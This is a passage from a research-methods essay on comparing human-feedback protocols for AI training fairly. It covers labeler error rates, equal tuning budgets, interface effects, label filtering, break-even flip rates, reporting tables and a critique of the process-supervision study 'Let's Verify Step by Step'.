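- c is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

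Suppose the claim is that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer has a list of 20 requirements. If only one fails, checking a requirement at random misses it 95% of the time, so q = 0.95. The variable c accounts for the chance that the organizer misreads the times.

In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong lets a false claim through. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most:

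1 − c · (1 − q)

If q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, this is 0.55. The person accepts the claim once enough checks pass and rejects it if any check fails. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule can keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, even if the AI system adapts its answers to earlier questions.

But more checks give a person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. The next table uses q = 0.5, a 5% limit on accepting false claims, and an AI system that always answers adequately.

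| Chance of doing each check correctly (c) | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |

A 10% error rate adds only one check but nearly halves the guarantee for true claims. A protocol that requires many easy checks can therefore look excellent if we assume a perfect person but be impractical for a real one. Comparing it with a protocol tested on people would apply different assumptions about human error to each, without a measurement to justify the difference.

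Splitting a hard check into smaller ones may still be worthwhile if it raises c enough. Zhang and colleagues model c as depending on effort, expertise and how demanding the check is, and fatigue limits the number of checks. In one of their examples, a person can meet the required limits by doing five small checks of a matrix calculation, but not by redoing the whole calculation with the same effort. The difficulty figures in that example are assumed, and the accompanying simulations used language models, so neither measures how reliable people are.

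A calibration task could estimate c, but an average wouldn't be enough for the proof. The limit has to hold after every possible conversation, including those where the AI system words its answers to confuse the person. If someone does 95% of ordinary checks correctly but only 70% after a misleading explanation, the proof has to use 70% or less.

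## Giving each protocol the same design work

Researchers can measure their labelers carefully, pay them equally and still favor one protocol by putting more design work into it. Design work includes choosing training settings, rewriting instructions, improving the interface, and deciding which items to label and which labels to keep. Any of these can change the result. In a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, a simpler prompt for the judge roughly halved debate's advantage for one pair of models.

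### What extra attempts are worth

Most training methods have *hyperparameters*, settings that developers choose before training. The learning rate, for example, controls how much the model changes at each step. Developers usually tune these settings, meaning they try several values and keep the best.

Suppose two protocols are equally good, and the score under each varies with its settings along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. A team tries 20 versions of its own protocol and keeps the best. Its expected lead depends on how many versions of the rival it tries:

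| Versions of the rival tried | Expected lead for the team's own protocol |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 0 |

The first few attempts matter most, so trying even five versions of the rival removes more than half of the lead.

When the team repeats the training and tests on new data, the lead disappears if the scores varied because of luck, such as the random seed for each training run, but remains if some settings really are better. A separate test set therefore protects against lucky results but not against unequal tuning.

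### Gains that shrank under equal treatment

Unequal tuning has led to misleading comparisons in several fields of machine learning. One is semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. The usual baseline is the same model trained on the labeled examples alone. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Oliver, Odena and colleagues gave this baseline and each newer method 1,000 tuning trials on the same network. The table shows error rates without and with the unlabeled data for two methods that recognize objects in photographs or digits in house numbers.

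| Method and task | Published errors | Published gain | Errors in the 2018 study | Gain in the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Π-Model, photographs | 34.85% → 12.36% | 22.5 points | 20.26% → 16.37% | 3.9 points |
| Π-Model, house numbers | 19.30% → 4.80% | 14.5 points | 12.83% → 7.19% | 5.6 points |
| Mean Teacher, photographs | 20.66% → 12.31% | 8.4 points | 20.26% → 15.87% | 4.4 points |
| Mean Teacher, house numbers | 12.32% → 3.95% | 8.4 points | 12.83% → 5.65% | 7.2 points |

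In the first row, 83% of the gain vanished, mostly because the published baseline was so poor. Mean Teacher's published baseline for photographs was about right, and its gain shrank because the method did worse on the shared network. A shared network can therefore put some methods at a disadvantage, so neither set of figures measures unfair tuning alone.

Design work alone improved results more than some of these methods did. Oliver and colleagues cut the error on photographs to 13.4% without any unlabeled data by choosing a larger network and training it differently.

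Neglected baselines also inflated results in metric learning, which trains a system to recognize which images show the same kind of thing. Papers often reported relative improvements of more than 100% over a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the available image pairs, for example 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 images. Later papers kept citing the low scores instead of running the old method properly.

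Some papers also used a better starting network for the new method than for the methods it was compared with. One such network identified birds with 48.7% accuracy before any metric learning, compared with 41.1% for the network the competing methods used. Many papers chose their settings using test results.

Musgrave and colleagues tuned each method for 50 rounds on separate data, then trained it ten times. On one common measure, the 2006 method ranked first of 14 methods on birds, at 68.1%. The best newer methods scored 85.5% against its 81.8% on cars and 76.2% against its 73.1% on retail products, relative gains of about 4%.

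In deep reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, a baseline's score can depend on which implementation a researcher uses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three implementations of one algorithm with the same settings on a simulated running robot. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who used the weakest implementation as a baseline could report a ninefold improvement just by switching to the strongest.

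Henderson and colleagues also ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and found a statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). This was one of 126 possible splits, so the result shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the papers they reviewed had used more than five runs. Henderson and colleagues didn't recalculate published gains, so there is no figure for how much of those gains would disappear.

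Oliver and colleagues asked researchers to use the same network for every method and to tune the baseline well. Musgrave and colleagues called for tuning on separate data and repeated runs with confidence intervals. Henderson and colleagues recommended matching the baseline's original score before trying to beat it, and publishing every setting for both the baseline and the new method.

### The same problem in language-model training

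Researchers have adopted these norms only partly. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that fair tuning was still uncommon in research on optimizers, the rules that update a model during training. Papers had reported that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. But in a recipe that several of those papers used for a small model, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast. Once the team had thoroughly tuned all eleven optimizers, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for the largest models tested.

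Wen and colleagues also found that giving every optimizer identical settings is unfair. Weight decay, for example, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion. The same applies to simulated labelers, where using the same value for both protocols can favor one of them.

Research on learning from human preferences has drawn similar critiques. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and it has many variants. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) found that some variants skipped a preliminary training stage and lacked a scaling setting that others had. They gave every method both, then tried at least six values of the scaling setting and four learning rates for each method.

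After tuning, every rival did about as well as DPO or worse. Equal treatment also helped two of the rivals, which improved once they had the missing stage and setting. The distinction that still mattered most was whether a method trained on the difference between two answers or scored each answer separately.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) similarly reports that none of 20 DPO variants, each run five times, did significantly better than plain DPO. But the study could easily have missed modest improvements. Plain DPO scored 49.76% on average, with a spread of 2.27 points. If that spread is the standard deviation and the variants' scores vary as much, a variant would have to lead by about six points to pass the study's strict significance test.

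These studies all compare training methods, not ways of asking people for feedback. They show how much unequal design work can affect results, but not how often it has determined the outcome of a comparison between feedback protocols.

### Improving the labeler's screen

Design work can also change the labels themselves. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, redesigned the usual screen for comparing videos of a robot arm moving cans. They randomly split 42 people into two groups, and each person judged 105 pairs of videos plus ten repeated pairs. One group saw the two videos side by side with a progress bar. The second group also saw key moments from each video, charts of unusual features, and messages that praised consistent answers or suggested a break. This group was shown very different videos first, to help them form criteria.

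| | Basic screen | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labeling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |

The differences in consistency and time were statistically significant, but the difference in mental demand wasn't. If we ignore ties and assume independent answers, people departed from their own usual choice about 12% of the time with the basic screen and 6% with the new one. Some of this improvement probably came from the extra time. In the earlier speed-accuracy model, spending 39% longer would by itself reduce the rate from 12% to about 8%.

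The repeated pairs may also have been easier with the new screen. The program chose them at random from pairs the person had already judged, so early pairs had more chances to be repeated. With the new screen, the two items in each early pair were deliberately very different.

Lyu and colleagues changed the charts, order and messages at once, so the study can't show which change helped. They also didn't train a reward model on the labels. The study is good evidence that a redesigned screen can make people more consistent, but it doesn't show that the labels were more accurate or worth the extra time.

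The new screen may also have changed what people were judging. With the basic screen, 18 of 21 people said they had overlooked how much power the robot used, and 14 had overlooked how hard it pressed on objects. People with the new screen reported noticing these features. This is an improvement if people care about power use and would otherwise have missed it. But if they cared only because a chart drew attention to it, the labels would reflect the designers' choice of charts.

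### Better measurement or a different question

Researchers can also train people to answer in the way the learning algorithm assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests this with a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains 50 for reaching its goal. As with simulated labelers, the algorithm can assume that people judge a path by its total reward or by its regret (the shortfall from the best possible play). These judgments can differ, since winning the lottery gives a high total reward even though buying the ticket was a bad bet.

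The researchers tried to move people toward judging paths by their total or by their regret. They displayed that number for each path, taught people to calculate it, or reworded the question. The neutral question asked which path people preferred, while the other versions asked which had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making." The table compares each group with a control group.

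| Change | Target | Fit between answers and target | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | Total reward | Better | Better |
| Displayed the number | Regret | Better | Better |
| Trained people | Total reward | Better | Worse |
| Trained people | Regret | Better | Better |
| Trained people, then switched games | Total reward | Better | Better |
| Trained people, then switched games | Regret | No clear change | Better |
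| Reworded the question | Total reward | Slightly better | Better |
| Reworded the question | Regret | No clear change | Better |

A closer fit didn't reliably lead to a better result. The group trained to use total reward had a closer fit but a worse result, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of working out a unique reward function from totals. Their conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards overlooks this exception. The training and wording experiments also had only nine or ten people per group, and the researchers judged the learned rewards from graphs, without a significance test.

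Everyone in the study had learned the game's scoring rules, so the researchers could check whether the algorithm recovered them. When it recovered them more often, the training had improved the measurement. In most real projects, labelers bring their own goals and there are no known rules to check against. A company could train labelers to prefer answers with citations and get more consistent labels that mostly reflect the company's preferences.

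Changing the question can also change what the answers measure. Two people can correctly give opposite answers about the lottery win if one is asked about the outcome and the other about the decision, so the algorithm has to interpret each answer according to the question asked. Rewording can have unintended effects too. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up also moved their answers significantly toward regret.

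If researchers train labelers for one protocol, they should test the training separately. They can assign people a known goal, train only some of them, and check whether the trained group's labels teach the system that goal more accurately. When the goal is people's own preferences, a separate group with no training in either protocol should judge the final systems, because judges trained like one protocol's labelers would probably favor that protocol.

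### Cleaning and selecting labels on one side

The delivery-game study also excluded every "can't tell" answer. Dropping doubtful answers may be reasonable when studying one protocol, but dropping them for only one protocol in a comparison gives that protocol cleaner labels.

Suppose two people with the usual 24% flip rate judge each pair, and the project keeps only the pairs on which they agree. If their errors are independent, they agree on 64% of pairs, and only 9% of the kept labels are wrong. Each kept label takes about 3.1 judgments. A majority vote of three people takes almost the same number of judgments per label and keeps every pair, but 14.5% of its labels would be wrong.

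A study that reports only the kept labels would make these people look much more accurate than they are. In the earlier example with two answers, comparisons and ratings performed equally well at a flip rate of 21%, so this filter could easily change which protocol appears better. In practice, the kept pairs would also be easier than the discarded ones, and the system would learn less about close calls.

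Choosing items well can improve results even when the feedback protocol stays the same. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares several collections of preference pairs using one fixed training procedure. Models trained on a smaller, carefully chosen mixture performed better than models trained on larger individual collections. If a study selected data this carefully only for the comparison protocol, readers could mistake the effect of selection for an advantage of comparisons.

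The simplest solution is to apply the same cleaning or selection to both protocols. When a step works for only one, researchers can test it separately. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) isolates the effect of selection in a training method by keeping the training formula fixed and changing only which pairs go into it. A study of ratings and comparisons could first use random items for both to measure the difference between the protocols, then repeat the comparisons with selected items to measure what selection adds.

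### Setting a design budget

A working rule is to give each protocol the same fixed budget for design work, such as 20 tuning runs, two pilot sessions with ten people each, and three revisions of the interface. These numbers are only examples, and a small project might afford five runs and one pilot. The team should set the budget before seeing any results and apply it as follows:

1. Start from the best published version of each protocol and reproduce its reported performance. An older protocol may already have had years of refinement, and an equal budget from now on won't cancel that out, so describe where each one started.

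2. Tune each protocol separately and report every setting tried. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes its search in enough detail to count the attempts. The first stage tried seven settings for DPO and twelve for a rival called SimPO, which has an extra setting to tune. If a protocol is still improving when its budget runs out, extend the budget for both.

3. Choose settings by the result that matters, using data kept apart from the final test. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that the usual measure of fit on held-out data was a poor guide to performance on later tests. The best settings also depended on the model, the data and the goal, so settings tuned for comparisons may not suit ratings.

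4. Count the human labels used for tuning. In the house-number task, many researchers trained on 1,000 labels but chose settings using about 7,000 more. Oliver and colleagues calculated that estimating an error rate to within one point could take nearly 20,000 labels. With only a few hundred, a long search would mostly pick lucky settings.

5. Use the pilots to fix the same kinds of problem under each protocol, such as unclear instructions, awkward controls and slow-loading videos. If one protocol gets charts or reminders, offer the other an equivalent or test it with and without them.

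6. Ask someone who favors the rival protocol to review its setup before the main study. They may notice a poor default that the team would otherwise miss.

7. Log the hours spent on each protocol, along with abandoned versions and data-cleaning rules. Two protocols can have the same number of revisions even if one revision took a day and another took a month.

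## Testing whether the ranking survives, and reporting it

Even when two protocols have equal design budgets, the labelers' real error rates are uncertain. A team that simulated both with a 10% flip rate may suspect that people would make more errors under the one that ranked higher. It can calculate the break-even flip rate for that protocol, at which the two would perform equally well, and then check whether real labelers' error rates are close to that rate.

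### What extra errors cost

The calculation needs a rule for how many more labels make up for a higher flip rate. The simplest case is a majority vote. Suppose n people independently judge the same pair, and each picks the worse item with probability ε < 0.5.

1. Give each correct vote a score of +1 and each wrong vote a score of −1. The expected score of a vote is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε.
2. The majority is wrong or tied only if the average score is zero or less, which is at least 1 − 2ε below the expected average.
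3. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how often an average of independent, bounded values can fall far below its expected value. For scores between −1 and 1, the chance of falling short by t or more is at most exp(−n · t²/2).
4. With t = 1 − 2ε, the chance of a wrong majority is at most exp(−n · (1 − 2ε)²/2).
5. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to collect n = 2 · ln(1/δ) / (1 − 2ε)² votes.

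The number of votes needed therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². A flip rate of 20% requires 1.8 times as many votes as a rate of 10%, 30% requires four times as many, and 40% requires 16 times as many.

The formula is better for comparing flip rates than for deciding how many votes to buy. At a flip rate of 24%, it gives 23 as the number of votes needed to keep the error below 5%, but nine are enough. One reason is that Hoeffding's inequality ignores how much the votes vary, as *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) points out.

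For reward models, the formula is only a guide. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) uses nearly the same bound for votes and cites a result by Angluin and Laird in which the number of noisy labels needed to train a classifier grows by the same factor. That result assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every item, but real labelers make more mistakes on close pairs and share misconceptions that extra labels won't correct.

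Random flips also remove a larger share of the information from easy pairs than the formula implies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 10% flip rate removes 36% of the information in a very close pair, as the formula predicts. The same flip rate removes about 75% of the information in a pair where the labeler would otherwise pick the better item 95% of the time.

### Where the lead changes hands

Suppose protocol A asks people to compare the pairs that the reward model is least sure about, and protocol B uses random pairs. In a simulation with 10% flips for both, A needs 1,000 labels to reach a target quality and B needs 2,000. If A's real flip rate is ε_A, it needs about this many labels:

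1,000 · (1 − 0.2)² / (1 − 2ε_A)² = 640 / (1 − 2ε_A)²

If nothing changes for B, A keeps its lead until it needs 2,000 labels. That happens when (1 − 2ε_A)² = 0.32, which corresponds to a flip rate of ε_A = 21.7%. A can therefore have twice B's flip rate and still need fewer labels.

But A's pairs are harder, so people may need longer for each one. If A's labels take 90 seconds each and B's take 60, B's 2,000 labels take 33.3 hours. In that time, people could give only 1,333 labels under A. Setting the formula equal to 1,333 lowers the break-even point to 15.4%.

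When both simulations used the same flip rate, the general rule is that A takes less time if:

(1 − 2ε_A) / (1 − 2ε_B) > √[(n_A · t_A) / (n_B · t_B)]

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of labels from the simulation, and t_A and t_B are the times per label. The next table varies noise and time together. Each figure is the flip rate for A below which A wins and above which B wins.

| B's flip rate | A's labels take the same time | 1.5 times as long | Twice as long | Three times as long |
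|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.2% | 11.0% | 5.0% | A never wins |
| 10% | 21.7% | 15.4% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 15% | 25.3% | 19.7% | 15.0% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 24.0% | 20.0% | 13.3% |

A table like this is more useful than a single winner because readers can look up the result for labelers like their own. For example, a project whose labelers err 15% of the time under both protocols should choose A unless A's labels take more than twice as long.

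The exact break-even points depend on the formula. For large majority votes, a sharper calculation lowers the two in the example from 21.7% to 18.4% and from 15.4% to 13.4%. Researchers should therefore use the formula to find roughly where the leading protocol changes, then rerun the simulation at several flip rates around that point. For demonstrations, they should vary the demonstrator's skill instead.

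Measured error rates are uncertain too. Suppose a calibration task with 200 answers under each protocol gives flip rates of 18% for A and 10% for B. By the formula, A would take about 39 hours and B about 33. But with so few answers, A could plausibly take anything from a fifth less time than B to nearly three-quarters more. The result to report is that either protocol could be faster.

### One column for each protocol

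Readers can only repeat this kind of check if they know what the researchers assumed about the labelers. A short table can show this, with a row for each assumption and a column for each protocol. For the invented example, it might look like this:

| Assumption | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Who labeled | 40 crowd workers, randomly assigned | 40 from the same pool |
| Practice | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
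| Minutes per label | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Pay | $16 an hour | $16 an hour |
| Measured error | 18% (13% to 23%) | 10% (6% to 14%) |
| Information and help given | Question and two answers, no AI help | The same |
| Votes per label | 1 | 1 |
| Labels discarded | 8%, for failed attention checks | 3%, for the same checks |
| Tuning | 20 runs, two pilots | 20 runs, two pilots |

Readers can use the table to spot effort that the headline result leaves out. For instance, replacing the discarded labels raises the estimates from 39 and 33 hours to about 42 and 34.

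"Not measured" is an acceptable entry. If one column has a measured error rate and the other an assumed one, readers can see that part of the result depends on a guess. For a simulated labeler, the error row should list the program's settings, including any β fitted on known rewards, and the human data they came from.

### Wording the claim

"More efficient" can mean several things, and a study rarely supports all of them.

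| Claim | What the researchers need to measure |
|---|---|
| A needs fewer labels | Labels needed for the same quality, at each protocol's own error rate |
| A takes fewer minutes | All working time, including practice, extra votes and discarded labels |
| A uses less expert time | Hours worked by experts, reported next to everyone else's hours |

The simulation in the example supports only the claim that A needed half as many labels as B when both protocols had a 10% flip rate. At the measured flip rates, A would need about 1,560 labels and B 2,000, so A probably still needs fewer labels, but it probably doesn't take less time.

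Reporting only expert time can leave out a lot of other work. A protocol that uses 10 hours of doctors' time and 200 hours of crowd work uses less expert time than one that needs 40 hours from doctors. That may be a good trade for a hospital with few doctors to spare, but readers need both the expert and crowd hours to judge it.

### What existing checklists ask

Researchers who study computer-generated language already have a much longer form. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) presents a datasheet for experiments in which people evaluate a system's output. The datasheet records how many evaluators took part, whether they were experts, how the researchers recruited and trained them, what they saw, and how well they agreed.

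Several of the datasheet's questions are too general for comparing effort. They cover whether evaluators were paid and had a time limit, but not how much they were paid or how long they took. There is a question about agreement between evaluators, but known answers appear only as a form of quality control. No question covers how many versions of a method the researchers tried first.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) also limits each datasheet to a single experimental design, so a study of ratings versus comparisons would need two, and readers would have to find the differences themselves. It makes sense to fill in a datasheet for each protocol and use the nine-row table as a summary. Belz and Thomson recommend completing the datasheet before the experiment, as part of a public plan. Researchers could do the same with every row of the table that doesn't depend on results.

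Similar recommendations exist for *human baselines*, the human scores that researchers compare with an AI system's score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should report about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. If a report uses a human baseline, it should describe the people and how they were recruited, how they performed and how the researchers obtained that performance, and how their test differed from the AI system's. If it has no human baseline, it should explain why and offer another comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against this standard. All three included some of the details, but inconsistently, and a few were missing from every report.

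The conditions under which people work can change how they rank against AI models. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 20 models on questions about images. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question were right 67% of the time, and 13 models beat them. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked were right 81% of the time, and only six models beat them. Of the 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues reviewed, only one mentioned a time limit for its human participants. The people in *HumanVQA* were taking a test, not labeling, but a labeler's accuracy could depend just as much on such details, so "two answers" is too vague an entry for the information row.

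The tuning row has the fewest counterparts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) comes closest, with a checklist for evaluators that includes running a pilot, calibrating their baselines and explaining how they trained their judges.

A checklist doesn't help much if researchers leave most of it blank. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 labeling tasks in language-research papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported the labelers' expertise for 87% of tasks but their training for only 19%, and released the guidelines for 34%. The field's main conferences adopted a checklist in 2022, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. Reporting was already improving before then, and improved more slowly afterward.

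*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in 284 papers in which people evaluated longer texts. The median paper reported 7 of 20 basic details. Only 29% mentioned payment, and none used a power analysis, which estimates how many labels a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The review counted even brief mentions, so these figures overstate how thoroughly the papers reported such details.

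Both audits measure what papers report, not how carefully the researchers worked. But they suggest another long form in an appendix would change little. A nine-row table is short enough to print next to the main result, where reviewers would notice a blank.

### Auditing a claim about process supervision

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), makes one of the best-known claims about feedback protocols. It compares two ways to train a reward model that checks math solutions. *Outcome supervision* gives the reward model a single label for whether the whole solution is right, while *process supervision* gives it a label for each step.

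To test each reward model, the researchers had it choose the best of many solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The process-supervised model chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, clearly more often than the outcome-supervised model. On 234 recent exam questions in math and science, the process-supervised model scored 72.9% and the outcome-supervised model scored 63.8%. The paper concludes that process supervision "significantly outperforms" outcome supervision.

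For the main experiment, the reporting table would look like this:

| Assumption | Process supervision | Outcome supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Who labeled | Hired people who passed a screening test | A program that checked final answers |
| Practice | 30 screening questions, later material on common mistakes | None |
| Minutes per label | Not reported | No human time |
| Pay | Not reported | None |
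| Measured error | At least 75% agreement with the key at screening | Not measured, but it accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Information and help given | The solution and the correct final answer | The correct final answer |
| Votes per label | Not reported | One automatic check |
| Labels discarded | About 26%, including those for quality control | None reported |
| Tuning | A search over settings, ten rounds of choosing solutions and retraining | Random solutions, plus one test that mixed in the chosen ones |

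The two training sets were very different. The process-supervised model learned from about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues mostly picked wrong solutions that their reward model at the time rated highly, and about 14% of the labeled solutions reached the right answer. The outcome-supervised model learned from 100 random solutions to each problem, roughly 1.2 million in total, none of them in the other set.

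The training set for outcome supervision had far more solutions, while the one for process supervision had human labels and carefully chosen examples. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the sets, each their best attempt at one kind of supervision, aren't directly comparable.

They then ran a much fairer comparison at a smaller scale, using the large process-supervised model as a simulated labeler for both protocols:

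1. A small model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem.
2. The large model judged every step, and a step counted as wrong if the model gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong.
3. For process supervision, the small reward model received the step labels up to the first mistake.
4. For outcome supervision, it received a single label, "correct" only if every step had passed.
5. A third version used automatic checks of the final answer.

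All three versions used the same solutions, and process supervision performed best at every size. Outcome labels from the large model worked better than final-answer checks because the model could reject a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

The smaller experiment is good evidence that a reward model learns more from step labels than from outcome labels on the same math solutions, because it removes the differences in selection and uses the same labeler for both protocols. The comparison may still be biased toward step labels, since the labeler was itself a process-supervised model and a smaller model of the same kind may copy its judgments more easily.

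The experiment supports the claim that process supervision produces a better reward model from the same solutions, but it doesn't show that process supervision takes less human time. Lightman and colleagues argue that process and outcome supervision take similar work, because a labeler who can't easily check the answer has to judge a solution by looking for its first mistake. This is plausible for a long proof, but a program could check the answers to these problems, so outcome supervision needed no human labeling.

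Choosing convincing wrong solutions made process supervision about 2.6 times as data-efficient. That gain came from selection, so it shouldn't count as part of the advantage of step labels over outcome labels.

The amount of feedback also matters. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that process and outcome supervision led to similar error rates on grade-school math, although process supervision needed less data. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between that finding and their own to scale. In their results, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision outperformed outcome supervision as the number of labels grew.

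Later work has narrowed the claim without overturning it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision as the number of steps grows. This rules out an exponential disadvantage but still allows a large one in practice. For example, if the factor were the square of the number of steps, outcome supervision could need up to 400 times as much data for 20-step solutions.

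*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares step labels from humans, a language model and an automatic method. The automatic method has a model finish the solution from a given step and checks whether it reaches the right answer. The automatic labels were noisier and worked worse, partly because a model can recover from a wrong step. Keeping only the 40% of solutions on which the automatic method and the language model agreed about the mistake gave much better results on a test of finding errors. The difference almost disappeared on the test that Lightman and colleagues used, which was choosing the best of many solutions. A study that used only that test could therefore miss large differences in how well reward models find mistakes.

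Step labels may also be less necessary than they seemed in 2023. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to check each step and then judge the whole solution, but rewards it only for the final judgment. The model can still get better at checking individual steps. The argument for why this works assumes that the steps determine whether the solution is right, and that the model can't judge the solution without reasoning about them. The method may not work where a model can guess the verdict from surface features.

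It's also unclear how far the 2023 result extends beyond math. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) lists this as an open question for fields such as medicine and law, where reasoning is less likely to follow clear steps and people may disagree about what counts as an error.

### If human studies cost too much

Calibration can be cheap, though a common objection is that few teams can afford to test people under every protocol. In the example with protocols A and B, collecting 200 answers under each takes 8.3 hours in total and costs about $133 at $16 an hour, before fees and setup.

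The break-even point also shows when a small study is enough. If A had needed only 200 labels in the simulation instead of 1,000, it would take less time than B up to a flip rate of about 35%. A measured rate of 18%, give or take five points, would then be precise enough to conclude that A takes less time.

With 1,000 labels, the break-even point is 15.4%, and distinguishing that from 18% requires about 1,500 answers, which would take 37.5 hours. Choosing the wrong protocol would waste only about six hours, so for a project of this size it makes more sense to call the result a tie and pick the protocol that is easier to run. The 1,500-answer study becomes worthwhile if the project needs 100 times as many labels, or if many other projects will rely on the result.

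Researchers can also use a small human study to check a cheaper labeler. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent about €6,300 of staff time labeling 72 tasks by hand. They used these tasks to choose and test a language model, which then processed the other 2,667 tasks for €8,300. The model matched the reference labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. Researchers comparing protocols this way would need a human sample for each protocol.

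A team that can't do even this can still publish the table of break-even points and make a conditional claim, for example that A takes less time than B if people err 10% of the time under B and less than 15.4% of the time under A.

### If nobody knows the right answers

Calibration needs known answers, but human oversight matters most on tasks where nobody knows the answer. Researchers have several partial solutions.

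One option is to use tasks whose answers the researchers know but the judges can't easily work out, as the debate experiments with hidden stories did. *FindTheFlaws* provides reasoning with the errors already marked, which researchers can use as calibration items. But a judge's error rate on these tasks may not carry over to harder ones.

Another option is to build an answer key by voting. Heinecke and Reyzin have many workers label a small set of items, treat the majority answers as correct, and use them to estimate each worker's error rate. This takes many labels. With an average error rate of 24%, their bound requires 62 votes per item to be 95% sure that all 100 answers in a key are right. The method also assumes that errors are independent. If most workers share a misconception, the key will contain it, and those who know better will look unreliable. This is a serious problem for tasks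 at the limit of human ability.

Disagreement between labelers puts a minimum on their error rate, even without an answer key. When two people give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. If pairs of labelers disagree on 40% of items under protocol A, the average flip rate is at least 20%, which is above the break-even point of 15.4%, so A would lose to B if B's flip rate really is 10%. This minimum holds even if labelers share misconceptions, but low disagreement doesn't show that the error rate is low, since people who always agree can all be wrong.

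Researchers can also measure how errors grow with difficulty. They could test judges on questions that a student can check, then on questions that need an expert, and then on questions that took a group of experts several days. If errors under a protocol rise from 8% to 12% to 17% across these levels, an assumed rate of 10% on even harder tasks would be hard to defend. Researchers couldn't determine the true rate from the trend either, so they should report which protocol wins at error rates from 17% to well above that.
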